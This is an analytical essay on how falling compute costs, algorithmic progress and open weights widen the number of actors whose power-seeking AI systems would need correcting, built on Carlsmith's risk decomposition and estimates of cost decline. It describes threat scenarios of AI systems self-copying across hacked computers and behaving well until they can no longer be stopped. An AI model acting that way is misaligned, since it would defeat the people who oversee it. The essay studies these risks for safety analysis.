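# How cheaper training and open weights widen the set of actors that AI risk correction must cover

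## What the correction premise claims, and whose behaviour it covers

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems kill most people or permanently take control of human affairs. This has never happened, so nobody can estimate its probability from past frequencies. Some researchers instead list the things that would all have to go wrong, estimate the chance of each one given the ones before it, and multiply those chances together. This kind of argument is called a risk decomposition.

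Arguments about AI risk usually include a premise about whether people would notice a misbehaving system and stop it in time. What this would require depends partly on how many people and organisations have such a system. That number rises as training a model to a given level of ability gets cheaper and as some developers publish finished models for anyone to download.

### Six premises and their product

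Many later writers start from the decomposition in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder. David Thorstad criticises the case for AI catastrophe in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, but still treats Carlsmith's version as a leading formulation of it.

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They base those plans on a model of the world good enough to represent what having more power would do for them. Carlsmith makes no claim about what goes on inside these systems; describing them as having plans and objectives only has to be accurate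 enough to predict what they do.

He worries that power helps with almost any objective. If training leaves a system with an objective its designers did not want, the system may also acquire money, computing resources or influence that they did not want it to have. Unlike a crashed plane, such a system would work against the people trying to clean up after it.

| Premise | In plain words | Carlsmith's probability, given the premises above it | Running product |
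|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | By 2070, people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | They have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Difficulty | Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways once in use are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive to release | 40% | 21% |
| Damage | Some released systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
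| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That outcome drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is about 5%, and he would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit all six premises. He raised the total to above 10% in a March 2022 talk, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, because he had become more worried, especially about the four premises from incentives to disempowerment. A May 2022 note in the original text gives the same figure.

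These numbers are uncertain. Carlsmith's total ranged from about 1% with his most optimistic values to about 40% with his most pessimistic. A long chain of premises can also bias the total downward, because someone who hesitates to call anything near-certain lowers the product with each premise they add. As a partial check, Carlsmith reduced the argument to three premises and again got about 5%. Rohin Shah put his own numbers on the six premises for the Alignment Newsletter and got 3%, which he then revised to 4%. He attributed the difference from Carlsmith's estimate mainly to his greater optimism about possible remedies, and called it tiny compared with the overall uncertainty.

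### What correction is, and where it enters the sum

Carlsmith defines correction as people noticing that an AI system has started to seek power in unintended ways and preventing it from gaining or keeping that power. In his easy example, a laboratory sees one of its systems trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the system down. In his hard example, a system has hacked into an unknown number of computers around the world and copied itself onto them, and getting rid of every copy might take something as drastic as switching off the internet.

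An AI system is easier to correct when one organisation monitors it and can turn it off than when nobody has a list of the machines to search.

Correction in this sense can succeed without anyone repairing the underlying fault. People may stop a system without learning why its training went wrong, or patch its behaviour without fixing the cause. For instance, developers who penalise a model for lying may end up with one that avoids only the lies they can catch.

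The disempowerment premise is the closest of Carlsmith's six premises to a correction premise, though none has that name. Carlsmith gives it 40%, and not something much higher, because $1 trillion of damage (about six Hurricane Katrinas) is far short of the loss of all human power, and people may bring the problem under control before it goes that far. Correction also affects the damage premise. He expects a good number of "warning shots", early and containable cases of power-seeking in weaker systems, so trillion-dollar damage would imply that the world had seen such cases and responded badly.

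If nothing ever stopped the escalation, the disempowerment premise would be certain and the product would rise from 5.1% to 12.8%. If the damage premise were certain too, the product would be just under 20%. Perfect correction after release would reduce it to zero, whatever the probabilities of the other premises. The 20% figure somewhat overstates the effect of correction, because unintended power-seeking can also fail for other reasons, such as when the system lacks the computing resources it needs or runs into rival AI systems. Even so, few other steps in the argument could change the result as much.

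Carlsmith describes large-scale correction as a feedback loop in which an incident leads to product recalls, new laws, international agreements and changed safety standards, leaving the world better prepared for the next one. For example, accidents contributed to a large reduction in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and societies have held back from human cloning. But the loop takes time, and very fast progress in AI would leave little. It also depends on visible failures, and a system capable enough to predict which attempts people will catch may behave well until resistance no longer matters. People can also understand a danger for decades without removing it. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and were approaching consensus on climate change in the 1980s, yet emissions remain a problem. Carlsmith concludes that correction may well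 be enough to avert catastrophe, but that this is not guaranteed.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose one company builds the first model able to do serious harm by seeking power. The model tries to copy itself to an outside server, but the staff notice, shut it down and retrain it. Has correction succeeded?

If a company catches and stops its own dangerous system, correction has clearly succeeded for that system. If "correction succeeds" means that people catch and stop the first dangerous systems, that settles the matter. But the phrase can also mean that people catch and stop every system of that capability at every later time, and then the company's success settles very little. A competitor may reach the same capability the next year and a university the year after, and somebody has to notice and stop their systems too. On this reading, correction must hold for as long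 as such systems exist (a continuing requirement) and for everyone who has one (an all-actor requirement), including people the leading developers have never heard of. Small chances of failure can then add up over time and across actors.

Carlsmith's wording points to the demanding reading, at least until 2070. The disempowerment premise is that *some* power-seeking will grow, in aggregate, until it disempowers humanity. Denying it means claiming that no system or combination of systems, whoever built them, will get that far before 2070. He also writes that civilisation would need "to correct the problem, and to prevent it from re-arising". When an audience member at the 2022 talk asked what an adequate warning shot would look like, Carlsmith answered that getting people's attention seemed easy, but he was much less sure that attention would keep the problem from coming back, possibly on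 a larger scale.

We cannot tell from the wording which actors the 40% estimate accounts for, though. A forecaster could give that figure while picturing a handful of well-known laboratories or thousands of scattered users. Carlsmith does expect the number of actors to grow, but this general expectation does not show how much he adjusted the 40% for it, if at all.

In a later essay he pulled the two kinds of success apart. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, counts the problem as solved once at least one actor has built superintelligent AI agents (far better than any human expert at nearly every cognitive task) and can safely draw on their main abilities, without humanity having lost control by then. He is explicit that this falls short of several stricter standards:

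- *Near-term safety*: no loss of control for roughly the first few decades after the first superintelligent systems.
- *Permanent safety*: no loss of control, ever.
- *Fully competitive safety*: safe methods cost so little extra that a careful developer can keep pace with extremely reckless ones, all the way up to the most capable systems anyone could build.

In his account, one actor's solution might come too late, because a rogue system could already be loose. The careful actor might also have too little of the world's power compared with incautious ones, or its safety methods might be too slow to use during a race.

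Carlsmith settles for the weaker standard because whoever meets it gains safe and extremely capable help with the remaining problems, including the danger from other people's systems. He also distrusts attempts to secure the whole future in advance. Almost every actor has a reason not to lose control of its own AI, so careful actors may be able to win over reckless ones by sharing information and safety techniques.

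These points are fair, and they show where the disagreement lies. A first success is enough if it carries over to everyone else, either because others adopt the same methods or because the first actor can protect them. Otherwise, the question must be answered again for each new actor. Carlsmith's middle standard, "adequately competitive safety", requires safe methods to put developers at so little disadvantage against their actual competitors that no loss of control results. How small that disadvantage must be therefore depends on who the competitors are.

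### Who counts as a capable actor

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function. Its *weights* are the stored numbers, often many billions of them, that determine its output for a given input. Training adjusts those numbers until the outputs score well. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations).

*Algorithmic efficiency* is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. It rises as researchers find better methods, so developers can reach the same capability with less compute. The *frontier* is the highest capability any developer has reached at a given time. As the frontier advances, a model can fall well behind it and still be as capable, and as dangerous, as it was at release.

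A capable actor is any person, company or state that can train, modify or run a model at a stated level of capability. Training, modifying and running a model differ greatly in what they require and in their implications for correction.

Training a model from scratch takes the most computing hardware, data and skilled staff, but it gives the developer the first chance to test the model.

Modifying a model means training its existing weights a little further, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. The change can be harmless, such as teaching the model the vocabulary of a trade, but it can also remove the original developer's safeguards.

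To run a model, an actor needs only a copy of the weights and enough hardware, owned or rented, to compute its outputs. When customers send requests to a developer's servers, the developer, not the customer, runs the model, and it can keep logs and cut a customer off. But once a developer releases the weights for download (*open weights*), it cannot recall the copies.

In the Bitcoin example, a single laboratory trains the system, runs it and could modify it, so the people who notice a problem can also stop it. When different actors do these things, noticing a problem and stopping it may fall to different people. The original developer may discover a dangerous flaw but have no way to reach the copies, while someone running a copy could switch it off at any moment but may not know what to look for.

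Capable actors can pose this risk without meaning any harm. Carlsmith counts an AI system as having "gone rogue" only if neither its user nor its designer intended the power-seeking. A system that tried to destroy the world because a doomsday cult built it to do so would be a different category of disaster. The correction premise covers careless, overconfident and unlucky owners, as well as careful ones whose precautions fail. Malicious use adds to the danger from widely available models, but it should be counted separately.

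There may be little time to prepare all these owners. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that open-weight models lag less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If a dangerous capability spread at that pace, the people who corrected the first system to have it would have less than a year before strangers could download something comparable. Does the number of actors who can reach a given level of capability grow from year to year? If so, have the people who put a probability on correction allowed for that growth?

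## How falling costs bring a capability within reach of more actors

The number of capable actors can grow even if nobody spends more, because the same money buys a better AI model each year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) built a simple model of this process in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) had asked in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* what would follow if AI systems needed less data to learn the same task, and Pilz and colleagues extended that reasoning from data to money.

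### From money to performance

Suppose a developer has a sum of money, i, to spend on training compute. The price and speed of the available chips determine how many operations, b, the money buys:

b = f_h(i)

The available training methods then determine how well the finished model performs, p:

p = f_a(b)

The function f_a stands for algorithmic efficiency. Substituting the first equation into the second gives performance in terms of money alone:

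p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time as chips deliver more computation per dollar and training methods get better. As long as there is enough training data, the same investment i yields higher performance p next year than it does this year.

If a company spends $1 million on training this year and the same again next year, its second model will be better than its first. Pilz and colleagues call this the *performance effect*. The company could instead spend less next year and get a model as good as the first, which is the *access effect*. Training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy, for instance, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

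The argument for the access effect rests on the assumptions that more spending always improves performance and that a small cut in spending never makes performance collapse suddenly. Tucker and colleagues made similar assumptions about data. Performance here means a direct measurement, such as a language model's error in predicting the next word. The assumptions are safer for performance than for capabilities, such as writing working code, which can appear quite abruptly as performance improves. In the model, an AI system therefore gains a capability once its performance passes some threshold.

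### One capability and three kinds of actor

Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor that spends heavily to advance the frontier, a secondary actor with a moderate budget (a small AI company, say), and an individual. At first none of them can train a model with "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investor can train one first, then the secondary actor, and eventually the individual.

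The source gives no figures for this example, so these are invented. Each year, a dollar buys four times as much as it did the year before. There are 3 large investors with $64 million each, 40 secondary actors with $1 million each and 10,000 individuals with $1,000 each, and their budgets stay fixed.

| Year | Cost of training a model with Capability X | Actors who can afford it | Actors at the frontier |
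|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $256 million | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | $64 million | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | $1 million | 43 | 3 |
| 9 | just under $1,000 | 10,043 | 3 |

By year 9, the large investors' $64 million buys training that would have cost about $4 trillion in year 1. They have probably discovered several newer capabilities that nobody else can afford yet, and those will spread in the same way.

Which of the two counts matters for correction depends on how capable a system must be to be dangerous. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, point out that a cheap smartphone can now beat a world chess champion, even though the strongest chess programs may go on improving indefinitely. We would have to count every smartphone if we were worried about machines that can beat any human, but we could watch just a few specialists if we were only worried about machines that can beat every other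 machine.

Carlsmith mostly defines dangerous systems by a fixed level of capability, since he compares them with the best humans and not with other AI systems. The correction premise therefore depends on how many actors can reach that fixed level. But whether such a system could take power also depends on what opposes it, which may include more advanced AI systems, so the size of the leaders' advantage matters too.

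As more actors become able to reach a given level of capability, the first developers can achieve less through their own caution. They may correctly conclude that a model is uncontrollable and decide not to use it. But Pilz and colleagues note that falling costs would still let more actors build such a model, making it much more likely that someone eventually does. If one uncontrolled system is enough to cause a catastrophe, the risk depends on the precautions of the least careful actors rather than those of the typical actor.

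Not all of the 10,043 actors who can afford to train a model will train one. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that the number of such models released would rise from 23 at the end of 2024 to 165 at the end of 2028 (with a 90% interval of 103 to 306). Over the same period, they expected only about 15 new models a year to come within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, with no upward trend.

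The 165 is a running total and the 15 is a yearly figure, which explains some of the difference between them. But the median forecast for the number of models added each year above 10^25 FLOP also rises, from 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028. Since a given capability takes less compute each year, the number of models that have it should grow faster than the forecast count. The forecast also draws on a database of notable models, which leaves out many lesser-known ones.

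### When the assumptions fail

The three-actor example assumes that budgets stay constant, that all actors benefit equally from better chips and methods, and that they can only use models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that all three assumptions are false.

Leaders have raised their spending much faster than others. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. This higher spending doesn't reduce the number of actors that can reach a fixed capability level. If the large investors in the table had spent $256 million each, they would have reached Capability X a year earlier, and everyone else would have reached it on the same dates. If secondary actors raise their budgets too, the number of actors that can reach a fixed level grows faster.

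*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) describes a "governance window" in which a few large organisations have a capability and can develop safety procedures before it becomes ubiquitous. It suggests that a very large investment by a safe organisation could lengthen this window. This is true, but only because the capability would arrive sooner, as the investment would not delay careless actors from getting it.

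Rising spending can reduce the number of developers at the frontier, because those that cannot keep up drop out. The size of this effect depends on how concentrated training is. Kumar and Manning note that if the largest training run uses half of all the compute that goes into a year's released models, at most two developers can train at that scale, while a share of 5% leaves room for twenty. They expected more developers to join the top group, so the number at the frontier may not fall as training there gets more expensive.

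Secret methods slow the growth in the number of actors that can reach a given level of capability. Leading developers have become reluctant to publish their techniques, and some large companies design their own chips, which probably cost them less to use than they cost outsiders. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is There "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much such advantages matter. They compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, after adjusting for training compute and release date.

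They found that some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. In the table, an actor with a handicap that size would still reach Capability X, but about three years late. Company-specific advantages and shared progress contributed about equally to the major developers' ability to reach a modest fixed score with ever smaller models, so part of the access effect reaches only some actors at first. At the frontier, by contrast, compute explained 80–90% of performance.

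The figure of 61 warrants caution. The compute figures for some proprietary models are outside estimates, and the study excludes reasoning models, which do extra computation before they answer. The company-specific advantages also include good data and engineering skill, along with any real secrets.

Even if every method were public, the need for engineering skill would limit the number of actors who can train a model. It is hard to spread a training run over a very large number of chips without bottlenecks that leave many of them idle, so fewer actors can train a model than can pay for one. This probably matters more for new capabilities than for old ones, because training runs for old capabilities have become cheaper and need fewer chips.

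Limits on data can either help or hinder actors trying to catch up with the leaders. Leaders who want new capabilities need more data than anyone has used before, so a general shortage would slow them down. Followers could still use the existing supply to repeat what leaders had already done, which would let them close the gap. But if a capability depends on data that one company owns, other actors may be unable to reproduce it until better methods reduce the amount of data it takes.

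The number of actors with a capability can rise overnight if a developer publishes a model's weights or thieves steal them, because anyone who gets a copy needs no training budget.

### Whether small budgets catch up with the frontier

In this model, leaders keep their advantage only while better performance is possible and worth having. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left little to gain. Once leaders reach a ceiling like this, other actors catch up, and the number of actors at the frontier also grows.

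Gundlach and colleagues argue that diminishing returns would eventually have much the same effect on language models. They compare a leader whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000. Each year, better chips and methods increase the effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) that a dollar buys about 3.9-fold. The leader's effective compute therefore grows about 14-fold a year, while the meek developer's grows about 3.9-fold.

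They measure performance by *loss*, a model's error in predicting text. Experiments suggest that the removable part of this error shrinks as a power of effective compute. If both developers start with compute C, the difference between their losses after t years is:

gap = A × (3.9^t × C)^(−α) − A × (14^t × C)^(−α)

A and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap eventually closes, but it widens first because the leader's term shrinks faster. With an α of 0.155, the value preferred in the paper, the gap peaks after a little over three years. With an older estimate of 0.057, it peaks after about ten.

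The evidence the researchers collected for this is mixed. Among commercial models, those in a fixed low price range had moved much closer to the best available on MMLU-Pro. But when the researchers compared models by size, a very rough proxy for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing. The theory also assumes that models learn to imitate a fixed body of human text. The researchers are unsure whether their conclusion still holds as developers increasingly train models through trial and error and on data that other models generate.

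Fogelson and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the earlier paper, have since shown that the answer depends on how we measure performance. If the measure has an upper limit, two developers' scores converge because both approach that limit. On a measure without a limit, assuming it grows reasonably regularly, their scores converge only if it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, and very few things do. If one developer's compute grows 14-fold a year and another's 3.9-fold, the logarithms of both grow roughly in proportion to time, so the first settles at a fixed multiple of the second. Taking logarithms again turns that multiple into a fixed difference, so the gap in log log C never closes.

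The same system can therefore seem to be catching up on one measure and falling behind on another. Tucker and colleagues give the example of a system that performs a task correctly 99% of the time, which on average completes 99 tasks before its first error. If it is correct 99.9% of the time, it completes 999. Accuracy has hardly changed and can never exceed 100%, but the number of tasks between errors has risen about tenfold and has no limit. Someone who checks every answer will eventually see little difference between a cheap model and an expensive one, but someone who wants a model to work alone for as long as possible may always prefer the expensive one.

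For correction, I think the important point is that the fixed-level count grows in both cases.

A score with no upper limit will pass any fixed value once compute has grown enough. A small developer's effective compute keeps growing as long as some progress is shared. Fogelson and colleagues accept that many small developers may eventually cross a danger threshold that only frontier developers can cross today, even if the leaders are further ahead than ever by then. The dispute about catching up is over how many developers will be at the frontier and how large an advantage the leaders will keep.

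How long a capability takes to spread depends on how fast costs fall, which is an empirical matter. In the table, individuals get Capability X eight years after the large investors do. If the cost only halved each year, instead of falling to a quarter, they would get it sixteen years after.

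## How fast the cost of a fixed capability falls

Better chips and better methods each make a fixed level of performance cheaper, and the two gains multiply. If a dollar buys h times as much computation each year, and the computation needed falls by a factor of a, then the cost falls by a factor of h × a. An N-fold fall takes t years:

t = ln N ÷ ln(h × a)

Researchers know h fairly well, but their estimates of a differ by more than a factor of ten.

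### What a dollar of chips buys

From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, the performance per dollar of the AI chips that companies bought rose by about 49% a year after inflation (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models and hardware. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* reports slightly slower growth for machine-learning chips between 2006 and 2021, with performance per dollar doubling about every two years.

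Performance per dollar rose only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A small developer may see a different trend from the average, because Epoch AI prices the chips that Google and Amazon design at what those companies pay to have them made, while an outsider who rents the same chips also pays a margin. The figures also use each chip's rated peak speed, and real training runs can fall well short of that.

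Cheaper chips alone would take 17 to 21 years to make a training run a thousand times cheaper. Any faster drop in cost has to come from better methods and data.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

The usual starting point is a 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who studied hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted an equation that relates a model's error in predicting text to its size and its training data. The equation also accounts for yearly improvements in methods, which let a smaller model trained on less data reach the same error. The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year.

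Some other figures are close to this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match the error of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. A blog post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), quotes a guess of about fourfold a year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and other researchers' estimate of about threefold, based on the falling prices of using open models.

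The 2024 estimate has two well-known weaknesses. First, it covers only *pre-training*, the first phase of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. It leaves out *post-training*, in which developers train the model further, for example by rewarding it for correct answers. Post-training has become an important source of progress. Second, the estimate assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, its first author, now calls that assumption clearly false. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he credits Parker Whitfill with the point that correcting it could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine, and he accepts this.

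*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure what models can do, not only how well they predict text. Few benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) stay useful for long, because weak models all score near zero on a hard one and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one. The researchers therefore put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on the difference between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and they linked the benchmarks using models that had taken several of the same ones.

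They then related capability, C, to training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

The constant k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). To estimate k, the researchers needed models that differed in compute but shared a training recipe. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach the same capability fell by a factor of about six each year.

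Most of the uncertainty comes from k. The first two Llama families imply fivefold and fourfold falls per year, but the third implies about twentyfold, and the researchers do not know why. Their full range for k is 1 (no progress) to 50. When they tracked the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models, their central estimate was nine.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025) gives a much higher estimate. The estimate is by Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Scher fixed a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and found the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. A line through these models shows how fast the minimum training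 compute for that score is falling.

Scher drew such lines for a dozen scores, using models released from March 2023 to September 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward scores with many record-setters was 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60 in the title. As a check, Scher compared two of Alibaba's Qwen models. The newer one came out seven and a half months after the older, took about a tenth of the compute to train and did better on the tests.

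The individual lines range from about twofold a year to 30,000-fold. The most extreme starts with xAI's Grok 3, which took an enormous amount of compute to train. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same band of scores with far less. Grok 3 had used much more compute than those scores required, so the drop doesn't mean that training became ten times as efficient in a week.

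A commenter argued that a method with such scattered results is unreliable, and that the results depended heavily on Grok 3 and another costly model, Llama 3.1-405B. Scher removed both models and got results of 16-fold and 44-fold, and the commenter withdrew the objection about those models. Developers also increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data, so newer models may look better than they are. The method also selects for errors, because a model looks like a new record if somebody underestimates its compute.

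Scher's overall estimate is that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. To make this testable, Scher took a DeepSeek model that had scored just under 66 with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and predicted that a year later, in September 2026, somebody would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23. The commenter forecast 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold fall, but expected real progress to be slower than this measure suggests. The two disagreed much more about the method than about the likely number, and both thought threefold was too low for this kind of progress.

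In a review for Epoch AI, Ho found published estimates of how fast the cost of a fixed capability falls, ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His best guess, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though he says this guess could change from day to day.

### Why followers can move faster than leaders

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Scher measures *catch-up*, the time between someone first reaching a capability with a certain amount of compute and someone reaching it with less. Progress at the frontier is the amount by which better methods raise the best achievable performance, for a given growth in compute. This is harder to observe, because comparing 2012 methods with current ones at today's scale would require training a huge model with 2012 methods. Researchers usually train small models and extrapolate instead.

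Catch-up matters more for correction because it determines when another actor can reach the same capability. There are several reasons to expect it to be faster than progress at the frontier.

A follower can learn from the leader's finished model. In *distillation*, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 3% of the compute. Followers can also use an existing model to write training material for a new one. The follower's compute total does not include the compute used to make the leader's model.

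A follower also knows that the capability is possible and may know roughly how the leader achieved it, whereas the leader had to try things without knowing whether any of them would work. And the first model to reach a level may have been trained wastefully, as Grok 3 seems to have been, which makes its cost easy for the next developer to beat.

Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main calculation to isolate what a single training run achieves. Scher objects that developers will normally use existing models to train new ones, so a measure of catch-up should include distilled models. Both choices suit their purposes, but Scher's is better here because a distilled model is as much of a concern for risk correction as any other model with the same capability.

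But a developer that catches up by distillation depends on someone else's better model. If leading developers became stricter about who could use their models, and for what, catch-up might slow. Scher mentions a report that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these estimates treat a year's progress as the same for everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that this is a mistake. The group includes the three researchers who wrote about "meek" developers, but this result is less encouraging for developers with small budgets.

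The 2024 estimate implies that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which inventions were responsible, the researchers took a small modern model, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested reduced it 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate savings. Even after they added published estimates for improvements they had not tested, such as better data, the total at small scale stayed below 100-fold.

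They then trained models of different sizes to see whether the savings grow with scale. They compared the LSTM, an older type of neural network for text, with the Transformer, which replaced it after 2017 and underlies today's language models. To reach a fairly high error, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach a lower error, which takes larger models, it needed 29 times as much. By contrast, the smaller improvements since 2017 seemed to help equally at every scale.

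The researchers extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's compute in 2023. At that level of compute, the switch to Transformers gives a 352-fold gain. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data, which the field adopted in 2022, contributes a further factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Measured logarithmically, 88% of the gain comes from Transformers and the 2022 rule, the two changes whose benefits depend on scale.

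At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, which is less than the improvement in chips over a decade. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with large budgets have gained much more from new methods than those with small ones. If so, estimates based on the largest models overstate how much developers with small budgets gain each year.

How much this protects against the spread of a dangerous capability depends first on what counts as small. By Epoch AI's price figures, a dollar of chips bought about 9 × 10^10 operations per second at 16-bit precision at the end of 2025. If chips make up half the cost of a training run, last four years and work at a third of their rated speed, $100,000 buys somewhat over 10^23 FLOP. That is about ten million times the compute at which Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 20-fold gain, and more than their 2023 reference point. Someone with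 $100,000 is a small actor compared with OpenAI, but can train with far more compute than those small-scale results cover.

Gundlach and colleagues define the gain from a new method as f(C), where the new method needs only C ÷ f(C) compute to match what the old one achieves with C. The gain therefore depends on the size of the run that a follower wants to match, not on the size of the follower's own run. If a leader had trained an LSTM with 10^22 FLOP and f were 300 at that scale, a follower with a Transformer could match it with about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, getting the full 300-fold gain despite the much smaller run.

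But the leaders had switched to Transformers long before they trained at that scale, so the models that followers had to match already included the gain. Without that gain, the other improvements in the 3,360-fold total come to less than tenfold over the whole period. The researchers give a similar example. The efficiency of the mixture-of-experts Transformer, a modern design, grows by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs at the ever larger scales of successive models, but it stays at about twice that of an ordinary Transformer.

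New designs probably aren't the only way to save compute, so this finding doesn't show that capabilities will spread slowly. Scher's data start in 2023, when the leading language models were already Transformers, and the compute needed for a fixed score still fell quickly. Better data, distillation and post-training could explain much of that fall, and Gundlach and colleagues did not test them. Ho points out that capabilities improved over the year before his review without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that more easily than gains that depend on scale can.

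Their figures for large models also depend on a long extrapolation. Their LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the compute at which they estimate the 352-fold gain. They acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. The experiments are good evidence that one large improvement depended on scale, but weaker evidence of its size in the largest models.

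Cunningham and colleagues take up the result in an appendix. Their main question is whether AI systems could speed up AI research enough to keep progress accelerating without more computing power. The conventional model, they write, is

C = A × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. They consider it refuted by Gundlach and colleagues' evidence, and offer an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only those with enough compute to use them:

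C = min(A, T) × T

They use this to show that better algorithms might achieve little until developers had more compute. The extreme model also limits the access effect. Suppose a dangerous capability corresponds to C = 10,000. An actor needs 1,000 units of compute to reach it when A is 10, and 100 units when A is 100. If A rises to 1,000, the actor still needs 100 units, whereas under the conventional model the requirement would fall to 10. Once the requirement stops falling, only cheaper chips make the capability more affordable.

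Nobody claims this equation is literally true, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation for the evidence. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. If compute became scarce, they would have reason to look for methods that suit small ones, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Small actors have that reason now, but fewer researchers to act on it. When Cunningham and colleagues put numbers into their main model, they set this problem aside and assume algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as in the 2024 estimate.

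### From $100 million to $100,000

The table estimates how long it would take for the cost of a training run to fall from $100 million to $100,000, a thousandfold fall (N = 1,000). It assumes that the computation chips provide per dollar grows 1.4-fold each year, a cautious figure within Epoch AI's interval.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the figure | Years until the run costs $100,000 |
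|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, upper limit for very small runs | 9.3 |
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, at 2023 scale | 6.4 |
| 3-fold | The 2024 estimate | 4.8 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 3.2 |
| 16-fold | Scher, median | 2.2 |
| 60-fold | Scher, weighted average | 1.6 |

The exact hardware trend makes little difference. Using 1.49 instead of 1.4 shortens the 4.8 years to 4.6 and hardly changes the rows below it. The choice among the last four rows matters more, but their waits differ less than their rates, since a rate 20 times as high only makes the wait a third as long.

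The first two rows are probably too pessimistic about small actors, since they leave out most of the ways a follower can save compute. The last row may be too fast, because it gives weight to a few very steep lines. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of March 2023, is a more concrete example. Scher's line for the band of scores GPT-4 was first to reach falls 8.6-fold a year until July 2025, or about 150-fold in 28 months. With cheaper chips included, the cost of matching GPT-4 on those tests would have fallen about 330-fold. At that pace, a thousandfold fall takes 2.8 years.

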